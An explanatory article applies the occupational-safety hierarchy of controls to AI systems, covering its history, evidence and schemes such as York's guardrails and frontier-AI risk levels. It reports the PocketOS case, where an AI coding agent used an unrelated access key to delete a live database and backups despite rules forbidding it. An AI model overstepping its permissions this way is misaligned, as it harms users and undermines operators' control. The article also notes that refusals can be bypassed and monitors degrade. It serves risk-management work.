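# The hierarchy of controls from occupational safety, applied to AI risk management

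## What the hierarchy of controls is and where it came from

The hierarchy of controls ranks the ways to protect people from dangers at work, from removing the danger, which comes first, to giving protective equipment to the people who face it, which comes last. Regulators, engineers and safety professionals use it to choose between protective measures, and some writers on artificial intelligence have recently borrowed it or the principle behind it.

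A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a toxic solvent. Exposure is contact between a hazard and those it can harm. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A control is any measure that reduces a risk. *Toward a Typology of Dynamic and Hazardous Work Environments* (Scharf, Vaught and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with a burning building. The building is full of hazards, but firefighters are not at risk until they cross the perimeter. Putting out the fire or keeping people outside would therefore lower the risk, and the hierarchy ranks putting out the fire higher.

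### Five levels in one print shop

The best-known version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US federal agency for research on work hazards. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five levels in order of preference: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment (PPE). NIOSH's example of substitution is switching from solvent-based to plant-based printing inks, and an imagined print shop can illustrate the other four levels.

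Elimination removes the hazard altogether. If the firm puts its catalogue online and stops printing, nobody breathes solvent vapour. People stay safe as long as the firm sticks to its decision, and no device or routine has to keep working.

Substitution replaces the hazard with something less dangerous. For example, a print shop can switch to plant-based ink. Safety then depends on the new ink being less harmful, including in combination with other chemicals in the building, and on the shop continuing to order it.

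An engineering control is a built-in barrier that protects people from a hazard without requiring them to act. If a printer keeps using solvent ink, for example, a hood with an exhaust fan draws off the vapour at the press. The fan has to run, and someone has to maintain it. According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls block the hazard at its source, prevent users from tampering with them and do not make the work harder.

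An administrative control is a rule, procedure, training or warning that works only if people follow it. The shop rotates staff between the press and the office so that nobody inhales vapour all day, and it limits who may enter the press room. The air at the press is as bad as before. A supervisor has to draw up the rota every week, and the staff have to keep to it.

PPE is protection that the exposed person wears or uses, here a respirator and gloves. The employer must select the right equipment, train people to use it and replace it when it wears out. The printer must wear it correctly throughout the exposure. If the respirator leaks, the printer breathes in the vapour because there is no other barrier.

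### Why the order runs this way

NIOSH's reason for the order is that the top three levels "control exposures without significant human interaction", while administrative controls and PPE require continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), a report for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, makes a much fuller argument and has a chapter on the hierarchy. The office argued that an exhaust system protects everyone in the room equally, while a respirator's fit depends on the shape of the wearer's face. Instruments can measure how well the exhaust system works, but a manager cannot easily check how each worker cleans, fits and wears a respirator, and people tend to be more careful when watched. Controlling the hazard at its source also leaves room for a backup. If an enclosure leaks, workers can still put on respirators,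 but a firm that starts with respirators has no backup if they fail.

The office had figures for PPE in ordinary use. One estimate was that hearing protectors reduced noise at work by about a third as much as they did in laboratories. In a government survey of 401 workers who had injured an eye while wearing protection, 94 percent reported that the object or chemical went under or around it, and only 4 percent reported a lens failure. Most of these injuries therefore happened even though the eyewear performed as its makers had tested it to. Since the survey covered only injured workers, it cannot show how many injuries the eyewear prevented. The evidence on respirators also pointed to problems in use, with inspectors citing faults in the employer's respirator programme in 40 to 70 percent of the inspections where they measured overexposure.

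The upper and lower levels are less distinct than NIOSH's wording suggests. Scharf and colleagues, several of them NIOSH researchers, looked at mining, farming, construction and transport, where hazards change constantly. They concluded that every level depends on workers taking action unless the hazard is completely gone. A rollbar on a tractor is an engineering control, but it protects the driver reliably only if the driver has fastened the seatbelt. Engineering and administrative controls therefore differ in degree, based on how many people have to act, how often, and what happens when one of them forgets.

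A substitute may be harmful in ways nobody has noticed yet. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of carbon tetrachloride, which industry adopted to replace petroleum naphtha and which proved toxic. By 1985, two of the chemicals that replaced carbon tetrachloride, trichloroethylene and perchloroethylene, were also under suspicion. The *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, published in January 2026, warns against replacements that escape strict regulation simply because little is known about their health effects. NIOSH tells employers to compare the new risks with the old before they switch. The same check makes sense for engineering controls. When US mines introduced remotely operated machines, they reduced the danger that a roof fall would trap the operator inside but increased the danger that moving equipment would strike someone.

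NIOSH describes elimination and substitution as the hardest levels to adopt in an existing process, but often the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. A print shop buying a press can choose one that runs on plant-based ink, but if it already owns one that doesn't, it may have to rebuild or replace it. In *Hierarchy of Controls and Inherently Safe Design*, Gressel (2005) told a conference of industrial hygienists, the specialists who measure and control harmful exposures at work, that they sometimes skipped the top of the hierarchy because it looked too difficult or expensive. Gressel argued that in many cases elimination or substitution costs less over the long term.

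### From dust masks to the five-level pyramid

No single author invented the hierarchy. The Office of Technology Assessment traced the preference for removing hazards through decades of American respirator standards. In 1938 the American Standards Association published a standard for protective equipment whose commentary called it "obviously better to remove the hazard" than to protect the worker against it. Its example was granite cutting, where an exhaust system should remove the dust before anyone considers masks. A 1947 textbook on industrial hygiene described respirators as a last line of defence. The 1959 revision of the 1938 standard moved the idea from the commentary into the text, and a 1969 standard made it the "primary objective" to keep the air clean by engineering as far as feasible. In 1971 the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator,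 copied that paragraph into its own rules, which made it law.

Those texts mostly distinguished two tiers, engineering controls and respirators, but other lists were longer. The National Safety Council, a private American safety organisation, gave four steps for preventing accidental injuries in its *Accident Prevention Manual*: eliminate the hazard, enclose or guard it, train people to avoid it, and prescribe PPE. The office's own 1985 summary counted substitution as a kind of engineering control and placed work practices and administrative measures between engineering controls and PPE.

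Health care produced a version in a different order. After outbreaks of drug-resistant tuberculosis in hospitals, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued *Guidelines for Preventing the Transmission of Mycobacterium tuberculosis in Health-Care Facilities, 1994*. The guidelines put administrative measures first, engineering controls such as ventilation second and respirators third. The working group included NIOSH staff and so knew the usual order. The nature of the hazard can explain the change, because transmission comes mostly from patients whose disease nobody has recognised, and a hospital cannot put a patient in a ventilated isolation room before diagnosing the disease. The administrative level also affects the largest number of people.

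The results were good but provide little evidence about the ranking. In three of the hospitals with outbreaks, transmission fell significantly or stopped where staff had adopted similar measures, but the hospitals had introduced several at once, so CDC could not separate their effects. CDC reported in 2005 that outbreaks had declined after hospitals widely adopted the 1994 measures. CDC's current guidance page, *Tuberculosis Infection Control*, still calls administrative controls the "first and most important level".

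In industry, the emphasis moved towards design. Manuele (2008), in *Prevention through Design (PtD)*, dates this shift to the early 1990s, when several safety professionals noticed that injury investigators were neglecting causes in the design of equipment and workplaces. The National Safety Council later created an Institute for Safety through Design, and NIOSH launched a national initiative, Prevention through Design, in 2007. Schulte, Rinehart and colleagues (2008), in *National Prevention through Design (PtD) Initiative*, define it as anticipating and "designing out" the hazards of new processes, structures, equipment or tools, from construction to disposal. They wanted to move responsibility away from individual workers and "up the hierarchy of controls", to the people who commission and approve designs. NIOSH's *Prevention Through Design* (2010) supports the initiative with a study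 that implicated design in 37 percent of work-related deaths.

This shift fits the way elimination and substitution became separate levels, but the sources establish only that the five-level list was in use by 2012, not when it first appeared. In 2001 Scharf and colleagues still printed three levels, with elimination and substitution as items under engineering. By 2005 Gressel was treating the two as the top of the hierarchy. An archived copy of NIOSH's *Engineering Controls* from October 2012 has all five levels as a plain list, which NIOSH called "one representation" of a traditional hierarchy. The list may well be older than the copy. The familiar inverted triangle appears in an archived page from December 2016, NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, and the graphic that the agency published that month, also titled *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016), is labeled "NIOSH 2015". *The Hierarchy of Controls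 as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* (2022) traces the scheme to Manuele's "safety decision hierarchy". On its blog, the company ThinkReliability credits the National Safety Council with an early version by the 1950s, but doesn't describe five levels.

Other versions are still in use. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* shows the five-level diagram, but its text still groups elimination and substitution with engineering controls. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) describes NIOSH's pyramid as just one version of a flexible concept and reproduces a "hierarchy of risk treatment" adapted from Z590.3, the American standard for Prevention through Design. According to *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS), a Canadian standard adds a layer for alarms and warning signs between engineering and administrative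 controls. For product safety, ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets out a related three-step method.

### Measured effect or reasoned reliability

Historically, the ranking is closer to a professional judgement than to a finding about which measures work best. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that it came from the experience of health and safety professionals. In 2016, NIOSH described the upper levels as "potentially more effective" but made a stronger claim about the lower ones, which it called "proven to be less effective".

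The broadest test is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review by Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022). It covers 100 studies of 120 interventions, found in searches that ended in July 2015, and compares their effects on injuries or close proxies for them. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when they worked without anyone at the workplace having to decide to use them. Training and coaching did less, and Dyreborg and colleagues judged training ineffective without other efforts. Safety rules and their enforcement had modest effects, but these could still add up because they reach so many workers.

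This supports the hierarchy's central claim, that protection is better when it does not depend on behaviour, but it does not confirm the five-step order. The review counts elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so it cannot rank the top three levels against each other, and PPE has no broad category of its own. Dyreborg and colleagues found too little evidence on administrative controls to judge them well. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality. The review also leaves out diseases from long exposure, the problem for which hygienists first developed the ranking.

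The hierarchy's order has only partly held when researchers have compared measures against a particular hazard. *Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain*, a 2020 review of ways to keep workers cool, found that changing the hot environment worked best, as the hierarchy predicts. Clothing such as cooling vests came second, although it is PPE, which the hierarchy ranks last. Many of the most effective measures also cost so much that they were essentially unusable.

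Most of the resistance to engineering controls has been about cost. OSHA estimated that a group of industries would pay nearly $130 million a year to meet its lead standard with engineering controls, compared with about $78 million with respirators. Neither figure included the work lost when respirators slow people down. Employers argued that they should be free to choose the cheaper method if a respirator gives equal protection. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a few employers, usually large ones with sophisticated programmes, had made respirators work, but most had not. It also noticed that nearly every safety professional at OSHA's hearings agreed that engineering controls were preferable, but many then argued that the principle did not apply to their own industry.

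Defenders of the hierarchy usually present it as a default order for considering feasible controls, rather than a strict ranking of their effects. It gives a reason to ask for evidence before skipping a level. OSHA tells employers to pick the most "feasible, effective, and permanent" controls and to combine several when no single one protects workers fully. CCOHS advises starting at the top and continuing down until there are enough controls. Scharf and colleagues went further and described the levels as "more like a simultaneity than a strict hierarchy", since a ventilated mine still needs trained miners with helmets.

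Employers can combine controls from different levels of the hierarchy. The Office of Technology Assessment defended installing ventilation even where it could not bring the air within the legal limit, because respirators often fail and a worker whose mask leaks is better off in cleaner air. It was replying to some employers who called such ventilation wasteful, since workers would need respirators anyway. Under OSHA's 1984 proposal on asbestos, employers would use engineering and work practices to get down to the existing limit of 2 fibres per cubic centimetre, and could then rely on respirators to meet a new limit of 0.5 or 0.2.

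## Placing AI measures on the five levels

To apply the hierarchy to an AI system, an organisation has to name the hazard and the people exposed to it, and decide what counts as part of the system. It can then list the possible measures, place each on a level, and start choosing from the top level.

Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws* (WHS stands for work health and safety) applies the same steps to AI as to any other hazard: identify the hazards, assess the risks, control them, and review the controls. According to Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* (2026), the agency expects employers to eliminate the risks or, where that is not reasonably practicable, to minimise them. This rule follows the hierarchy's principle but does not include its five levels. *Digital Work Systems Tool v3*, a guide from trade unions in the state of Victoria, refers to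 the hierarchy by name, stating that a "regulated hierarchy of control" covers certain risks of automation and algorithmic management, including psychosocial ones such as stress.

### Naming the hazard and drawing the boundary

A print shop can look for an ink that sticks to paper without giving off toxic vapour, because the vapour isn't what makes the ink useful. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, is often dangerous because of the same ability that makes it useful. For example, an agent that cannot delete records cannot help a customer who asks a firm to erase their data.

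In *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, the software trainer Hillel Wayne applies all five levels to an accident that didn't involve AI. As a junior developer, Wayne typed a command into the wrong window and deleted a company's live database. Wayne separates essential hazards, which a firm needs for its work, from inessential ones, and argues that a firm can eliminate only the inessential ones. At the top level of the hierarchy, then, the firm mainly asks whether it needs the hazard at all.

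Whether a measure counts as removing a hazard also depends on how the hazard is defined. Taking away an agent's delete function removes the hazard if it is defined as the agent's ability to delete records. If the hazard is defined as an agent that acts on letters from strangers, most of it remains, because a misleading letter could still get the agent to send someone's address to the wrong person.

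According to Austin Long's *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), safety engineers draw a system boundary around the parts of the world they are responsible for, usually the parts they control, and treat the rest as the environment. If the boundary is too small, some risks go unaddressed, and if it is too big, the engineers have to answer for risks they cannot influence.

An accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows how easily a firm can draw the boundary too small. According to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, an interview with PocketOS's founder, an AI coding agent working on a routine task ran into a login problem in a test environment and found an access key in an unrelated file. The firm had created the key to manage internet domains, but the key also gave full control of the live system. The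 agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's data and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage that also affected PocketOS's customers.

A boundary around the agent and the test environment would have left out the key, the live database and the hosting company, Railway. Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation. PocketOS could have moved or restricted the key, but only Railway could change the interface, as it later did. The boundary therefore has to cover what an agent can reach, which may be much more than its task requires.

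Long doubts that this is only a matter of care, arguing that anyone who applies safety engineering to advanced AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. Researchers study these problems under the name "agent foundations", the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals. A patient engineer can still draw the boundary for a shop's mail agent with four tools and one access key, but this becomes harder as agents get better at finding routes that nobody listed.

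### A factory run by algorithms

*You vs. the Robot Factory* (John Sadowski, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to bring AI into occupational hygiene. NIOSH funded the article, but the views are the author's own. Sadowski imagines a chemical factory where algorithms control the reactions, run the ventilation, drive the vehicles and send workers instructions on their phones. He proposes a science of "algorithmic hygiene" to find the hazards there by linking an algorithm's characteristics, such as its training data or how far workers trust it, to effects on health. Sadowski based the proposal on an informal literature review and conversations with practitioners, and offers it as a starting point.

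Sadowski argues that software has no physical substance and so cannot create a new physical, chemical or biological hazard. A forklift can hit someone whether a person, a fixed program or a trained algorithm steers it. The algorithm changes how likely a collision is and the circumstances in which it happens. But algorithms can directly cause psychosocial hazards, for instance when unexplained behaviour or a pace of work set by a machine puts people under stress.

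Hygienists can therefore keep many of their old methods. They can read the incident reports on the forklift and measure the air that the automated ventilation delivers, even if they know nothing about the software. Knowing more about the software helps them ask better questions. A ventilation system trained in dry California may malfunction in humid Florida, and a vision system trained on an unrepresentative group of people may fail to recognise some workers. This approach suits factories better than offices. When an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the hazard is the software's own ability, and there is no physical machine to inspect.

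For controls, Sadowski distinguishes "prevention through work design", which the organisation using the system can carry out, from "prevention through software design", which only the developers, who often work for an outside vendor, can carry out. For the forklift, work design includes training everyone nearby in how it behaves. Software design includes choosing training data that match the building and having the software explain the forklift's behaviour in terms people understand.

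This split shows who can act, but not which of the five levels a measure belongs to. An on-screen explanation is part of the software, but it protects workers only if they read it and step aside, so it belongs with warnings at the administrative level. Sadowski doesn't list the five levels, but prefers controls built in at the design stage to "downstream" ones that a firm adds once the system is in use.

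Sadowski also argues for elimination. Firms sometimes adopt a trained algorithm for its "cool factor" when ordinary software or a person would do the job just as well. The factory's ventilation system, for example, uses machine vision to detect when someone enters a restricted area, and increases the airflow or shuts off dangerous machinery in response. Sadowski suggests that a laser curtain or a door with a switch might be safer.

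Whether this is elimination depends on which hazard is meant. The firm has eliminated the trained algorithm and with it the chance that the camera fails to recognise someone. But the dangerous machinery is still there, and by Sadowski's own principle it is the physical hazard. The curtain and the camera it replaced are both engineering controls against that hazard. The firm has therefore swapped one engineering control for a more reliable one, which is still worth doing because a door switch has fewer ways to fail and a technician can test all of them.

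*Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025) summarises the article for NIOSH. It keeps the article's principles and the split between work design and software design, but leaves out the passage on elimination. The bulletin also covers a 2024 commentary that Howard, NIOSH's director, wrote with Schulte. The commentary offers five options: new skills for safety staff, joint evaluations by developers and safety practitioners, independent audits, certification, and methods for building the evidence that a system is safe.

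Howard and Schulte number these options but do not rank them by effectiveness. Most of them produce knowledge about a risk, so someone still has to choose a control afterwards. According to CDC's summary of the commentary, eliminating risks before deployment fits the idea of prevention through design, but employers and safety staff would find it burdensome to learn to verify a system's safety themselves. The difficulty of checking a complex system matters less where the employer can simply decline to install one.

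The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) suggests administrative policies, engineering adjustments or PPE when a system enters the workplace. These are three of the five levels, but the paper does not rank them. Its framework also includes removing a hazardous system, but as the last of seven stages in the system's life, whereas a safety manager using the hierarchy would raise that possibility first.

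### An illustration: the agent that can delete records

As an illustration, imagine an online shop whose AI agent answers customers' mail. It can look up orders, correct addresses and delete a customer's record on request. The hazard is its ability to delete records, and the people exposed are the customers, who could lose their order history, warranties and store credit. The shop might consider these measures:

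| Level | Possible measure | What protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Staff answer the mail without an agent, or the agent has no means of deleting a record | The shop keeping to its decision |
| Substitution | A fixed script deletes the account of a logged-in customer who fills in a form | The script having fewer or milder faults than the agent |
| Engineering control | Code outside the AI model caps deletions per hour and first copies each record to storage the agent cannot reach | The code and the storage working, and someone maintaining them |
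| Administrative control | An employee approves each deletion | The employee checking every request with care |
| PPE | Customers keep their own copies of orders and receipts | Each customer having saved a copy beforehand |

One of the two measures in the top row removes the agent. Employees then delete records by hand, and they can also delete the wrong thing, as in Wayne's accident. The other removes only the delete function, so the agent still answers mail but passes requests for erasure to an employee.

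A measure can also eliminate one hazard and do nothing about another. In an essay on software incidents, Lukas Schwab gives the example of deleting a shop's disused table of sensitive data instead of trying to secure it. This protects customers against a leak but doesn't protect the shop against losing the records.

Wayne suggests another kind of substitution, a database that only adds entries, so "deleting" a record means adding a note that it is deleted. The shop could then undo a mistake in seconds. But the data of customers who asked for erasure would stay on the shop's servers, which creates a privacy hazard. The shop has to compare the new risk with the old, as with the solvents that replaced carbon tetrachloride.

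The cap limits the size of an accident but does little to make one less likely. If the limit is ten deletions an hour, ten customers can still lose their records in the first hour. The copies are harder to place. Wayne leaves database backups out of the hierarchy because it is about preventing injury, and backups help with recovery. That seems right for a nightly backup that takes a day to restore. A copy that the code makes before each deletion, and that the customer can restore with one click, works more like a guard, since it prevents the lasting loss the shop is worried about. PocketOS's backups could neither prevent lasting loss nor help with recovery, because the agent deleted them along with the original data.

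Staff approval combines an engineering control, the code that refuses to delete a record without approval, with an employee who has to spot the wrong request. Wayne describes how developers get used to typing "y" at a confirmation prompt without thinking. A prompt that makes them type the database's full name is stronger, and Wayne discussed at length whether it is an engineering or an administrative control. For the shop, it makes sense to classify approval by its least reliable part, the employee, who may well approve a deletion unread after approving two hundred correct ones. Approval therefore belongs at the administrative level.

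### Permissions, instructions and protective equipment

Removing a permission could be classed as elimination or as an engineering control. Wayne treats permission settings as engineering controls and offers the rule of thumb that engineering controls can fail and substitutions cannot. An administrator can set a permission wrongly, and the deletion then goes through. But a customer might say that an agent without permission to delete poses no danger of deletion, whatever the mechanism. Requiring that nobody could ever restore the ability would also be too strict a test for elimination, since a print shop that stops printing could start again too.

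The better test is whether safety depends on a barrier continuing to work. If the shop's database still accepts delete commands from the agent's side and a setting blocks them, the setting is an engineering control. If the agent can reach no tool, key or account that deletes anything, the shop has eliminated the hazard. This second condition is hard to meet. In the PocketOS case, removing the delete permission from the agent's own account would have achieved little, because the agent could read a file containing a more powerful key.

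The shop could give its agent a written instruction never to delete a record unless the customer has clearly asked. The commenter maxbond, one of the few writers to apply the names of the levels to an AI agent, called prompting "an administrative control" in a Hacker News reply to jeremyccrane's *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. Maxbond's reason was that a language model can produce any sequence of words or commands, including the one that destroys a database, however much prompting it receives.

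*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* makes a similar point about an imagined charity whose agent has instructions to keep donors' details confidential. The instruction is text that influences the model's output but does not limit what the agent can do. If the agent passes 10,000 tests without a leak, the charity has good evidence about those tests but no proof that a leak is impossible. Further training changes the model itself but does not guarantee confidentiality either.

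An instruction to a model is arguably an engineering control instead. In Wayne's summary, engineering controls change the technology and administrative controls change the people. By that wording, the instruction changes the technology. The software also supplies it every time, so nobody has to remember it, and a model does not get tired as a worker does.

The reasoning behind the hierarchy's order suggests the opposite, because an instruction to a model, like a rule for staff, works only if it is followed. PocketOS's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but the agent issued one anyway. ServiceNow has an interest in telling this story because it sells software for supervising agents, and a single accident cannot show how often such rules fail. It does show that the agent could break the rule. Instructions therefore fit best at the administrative level,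 as long as the organization remembers that the "worker" who has to comply is also the source of the hazard.

Of the five levels, PPE fits AI worst. Wayne calls it the least applicable to software, because anything placed between a person and a program is usually more software. Wayne's tentative examples include a red background for windows connected to the live system and, in security, password managers. Schwab classes automated monitoring as part administrative control and part PPE, since someone has to respond to the alarm and then limit the damage.

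Asking who is exposed helps to place a measure. An alarm at the shop goes to an employee, who stands to lose no records, so responding to it is an administrative control. Customers' own copies are PPE in the original sense, because the people at risk have to obtain the protection and use it correctly. They are weak protection, since most customers won't think to save a receipt until it is gone. For some harms no PPE exists, such as when the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger.

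### Starting from the top

Once the shop has placed the measures, it can check how many customers want their records erased. An employee can handle three requests a week, so the agent would need no delete function. For three hundred a week, a form and a script may be enough. The shop has a reason to let the agent delete records only if the requests are too varied for a script. It would then want the cap, the copies, and staff approval for unusual cases.

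Schwab recommends that teams reviewing an incident label each proposed control with its level. Schwab complains that teams which ask only for several layers of protection tend to make small improvements to the existing design and count weak measures as strong ones. They add a training session and an alarm, for example, without asking whether they could remove the component that failed.

Labelling also shows which rules could move up a level. At one of Wayne's jobs, staff were supposed to release new software only at quiet times of day. The team added a check to the release program so that it would not run at peak times. Wayne thinks software suits this kind of change because people build every interface from scratch and can rebuild it more cheaply than a hydraulic press. The shop could likewise turn an instruction to delete no more than ten records an hour into a limit enforced by code.

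Such limits can also get in the way of legitimate work. Wayne warns that strict access rules can slow an urgent repair, and the release program had an option to override the check. The shop's cap would hinder an employee who has to clear a thousand fake accounts after a fraud. If managers get used to lifting the cap by hand, it will protect customers no better than an administrative control.

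## Other rankings made for AI systems

Most writers on AI have sorted safety measures by schemes other than the five NIOSH levels. Some of these schemes only group the measures. Others rank them, but the rankings differ in what they put first.

### Four strategies from engineering

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, proposed an early scheme in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). Varshney looked for a machine learning counterpart to each of four safety strategies that Möller and Hansson had identified across many branches of engineering. In machine learning, developers build software by training it on data, usually to make as few errors as possible on average over examples like those it has already seen. Varshney objected that this does little about situations missing from the examples, and that harm often occurs in rare or unexpected conditions.

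The first strategy, inherently safe design, excludes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen is inherently safe in this sense, whereas equipment that stops hydrogen from igniting only controls the hazard. For machine learning, Varshney suggests using models that people can understand and leaving out data with no causal link to the outcome. Both can make a model somewhat less accurate.

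*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives an example from IBM, which wanted to predict which employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on a model made of readable rules. From the rules, the team could see that some predictions relied on contracts that tied staff to IBM for a fixed period after it had bought their company, a pattern that would not last. Readable rules are partly an administrative control, since someone has to spot the problem in them, while leaving out the misleading data is closer to elimination.

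Even leaving data out may not remove the hazard. Varshney and Alemzadeh also studied loans for solar panels in rural India, where a surname is a strong sign of religion and caste. Using surnames made the predictions slightly more accurate but less fair. Leaving surnames out does not guarantee fairness, because other details on the form may also indicate religion and caste.

They propose the second strategy, a safety reserve, for such cases. An engineer who expects a beam to carry one tonne may build it to carry three. A lender can similarly limit unequal harm, for instance by requiring that a protected group's risk be at most 5/4 of everyone else's. If the model wrongly rejects 8 percent of other applicants, it may wrongly reject at most 10 percent of the protected group.

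Varshney also gives a version for unknown conditions. Let R(h, θ) be the expected harm from a model h under conditions θ, and R*(θ) the expected harm from the best model for those conditions. The developer chooses the model whose largest ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ) across the possible conditions is smallest. Suppose a model errs in 6 percent of cases in summer, when the best possible rate is 5 percent, and in 12 percent in winter, when the best is 4 percent. The ratios are 1.2 and 3, so the developer would work on the winter errors, even if the summer results got somewhat worse.

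In the third strategy, safe fail, a system stays safe when it stops doing its job, as a circuit does when a fuse blows. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person, but it is hard to determine when it should. Software often estimates a model's confidence from how far a case lies from the boundary between two answers, and that distance is a poor guide where there were no training examples. IBM's data included an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and it had no similar cases. The team had people examine such cases by hand. Human review is too slow for a system that acts within milliseconds, which needs something like the switch that stops a train when the driver lets go.

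The last strategy, procedural safeguards, covers audits, training and warnings. Varshney adds software interfaces that guide inexperienced users, and the publication of code and data so that outsiders can inspect them.

The four strategies run from removing a hazard to relying on procedures, much like NIOSH's levels, but Varshney does not rank them or say that a developer should try a safety reserve before a safe failure. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply all four together to a surgical robot. The surgeon follows the robot's plan for the stitches and corrects it as tissue moves, planners allow a margin for uncertainty, the team can switch to surgery without the robot, and engineers simulate rare faults beforehand. For a risk manager, the scheme's advantage over NIOSH's levels is that it directly addresses how much margin a system has and what happens when it fails.

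### York's preference for barriers outside the model

*AI Guardrails*, a white paper by four safety researchers at the University of York, McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, ranks its measures in five tiers. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) dates its release to 20 December 2024 and presents it as a response to loose use of the term "guardrails", especially for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The white paper's examples are stall protection on a drone, a triage chatbot, a clutch controller, the reading of pathology samples and the treatment of sepsis.

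The ranking separates extrinsic controls, which act from outside the AI model, from intrinsic controls, which are part of it. Extrinsic controls that engineers can assure by conventional methods come first.

Stall protection shows the advantage of checking an AI model's commands with separate, ordinary code. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. If a model flies a drone, the code can compare the angle with a fixed limit and override any command that would exceed it. Engineers can read that code, test it at and around the limit, and check what it does if a sensor fails, without needing to know why the model gave a dangerous command. Nobody can examine a large trained model as thoroughly, and as Varshney pointed out, its behaviour is hardest to predict in conditions that its training data did not cover.

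The preference for external limits depends as much on how easily engineers can show that a control works as on how well it works. A change inside the model might prevent more accidents than an external limit, but engineers would find that harder to show. The preference also suits firms that buy their AI, since they can often put a barrier around a model they cannot change.

An external barrier needs a limit that someone can specify in advance, such as an angle for a drone's wing. No single number separates safe from unsafe advice for a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care. A simple rule could still send everyone who mentions chest pain to a nurse, but it would miss patients who describe the symptom in other words.

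McDermid and colleagues call the order of their third and fourth tiers debatable, so a risk manager should not choose a third-tier measure over a fourth-tier one because of its tier alone.

### Product safety and the order from data to ecosystem

ISO/IEC Guide 51 guides writers of product safety standards. Its three-step method starts with inherently safe design, then adds guards and protective devices, and ends with information for users. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning for this order in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Protection that comes from a product's own characteristics is likely to last, while even a well-designed guard can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow the information they are given.

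This is close to NIOSH's reasoning, but Guide 51 addresses the product's designer instead of the employer who uses it, so elimination and substitution both become design decisions. A saw manufacturer can change the blade, fit a guard and print a warning, but cannot organise a customer's shifts or check that workers wear goggles. An AI developer is in a similar position once customers start using its model.

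Ziosi and colleagues borrow the method's principle to arrange measures for frontier AI, their term for the most capable general-purpose systems. They use four levels:

- Data: developers filter what a model learns from, for example by removing material that would help someone build a chemical weapon.
- Model: developers change the trained model, for instance with further training on human feedback or with "unlearning", which tries to remove a dangerous ability.
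- System: software around the model monitors it, steers its output or blocks dangerous requests and answers.
- Ecosystem: developers give others information and tools, such as documentation and incident reports, so that they can protect themselves.

Data comes first in the ranking because it acts early and resembles inherently safe design. A model that never learned how to make a weapon doesn't need a safeguard to stop it from explaining how. Documentation comes last, as information for users does in Guide 51, and does not reduce risk directly.

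Ziosi and colleagues present the order as an attempt to follow the principle, but they also give reasons to doubt it. Developers find it hard to filter training data because the same text can be harmful in one context and useful in another, and because their filters handle many of the languages on the internet badly. Filtering also seems to work better for some hazards, such as specialised scientific knowledge, than for simpler tendencies such as abusive language. A ranking is meant to help developers choose measures in advance by their expected effectiveness, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that these problems cast doubt on whether developers can do so.

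Another problem with the model level is that its measures can fail as a guard can, even though they are characteristics of the product. Guide 51 treats such characteristics as reliable because they usually do not change. A saw built with a slower blade, for example, normally stays slow. But a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may stop refusing when a user disguises the request, and further training can bring back an ability that unlearning seemed to have removed.

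The four levels also describe where a measure acts, which does not always show how it reduces the risk. For example, taking the delete tool away from the online shop's mail agent removes the hazard, so it would count as inherently safe design under Guide 51. But in the order from data to ecosystem, it belongs to the system level, below retraining the model to use the tool more carefully. A manager who followed that order literally would consider retraining first, although it is the weaker measure.

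### Where the two orders conflict

York's ranking and the one by Ziosi and colleagues both start from safety engineering but give developers opposite advice. York favours a barrier outside the model, while Ziosi and colleagues favour changing the data that goes into the model, then changing the model itself, and rank barriers around it third.

The two sides disagree partly because they fear different failures. A barrier has to work every time the model runs, and someone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without the barrier. Data filtering needs no upkeep, and its effect remains in every copy of the model. But a developer may not discover that the filter missed something until the model shows the dangerous ability, whereas an engineer can test a simple barrier before anyone depends on it.

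The type of hazard also matters, because York's order works best where a machine or a computer can recognise the dangerous act by a simple rule. The shop can write code that stops the model after ten deletions, so it has little reason to search the training data for whatever might lead the model to make an eleventh. The shop probably could not change that data anyway, since it bought the model from a developer.

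A chatbot's knowledge of chemical weapons is different because no short rule can identify every harmful explanation, so developers use a second trained model to screen requests and answers. This screen is outside the first model, but engineers cannot assure it as they can a drone's stall protection, so York's main reason for preferring an external control is much weaker. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such monitoring can lose accuracy as users and models change. They describe it mainly as a way to detect trouble, and detection reduces risk only if someone or something responds in time. The case for starting with the data is stronger here, provided that filtering the training data keeps the knowledge out of the model and the model does not need it for legitimate work.

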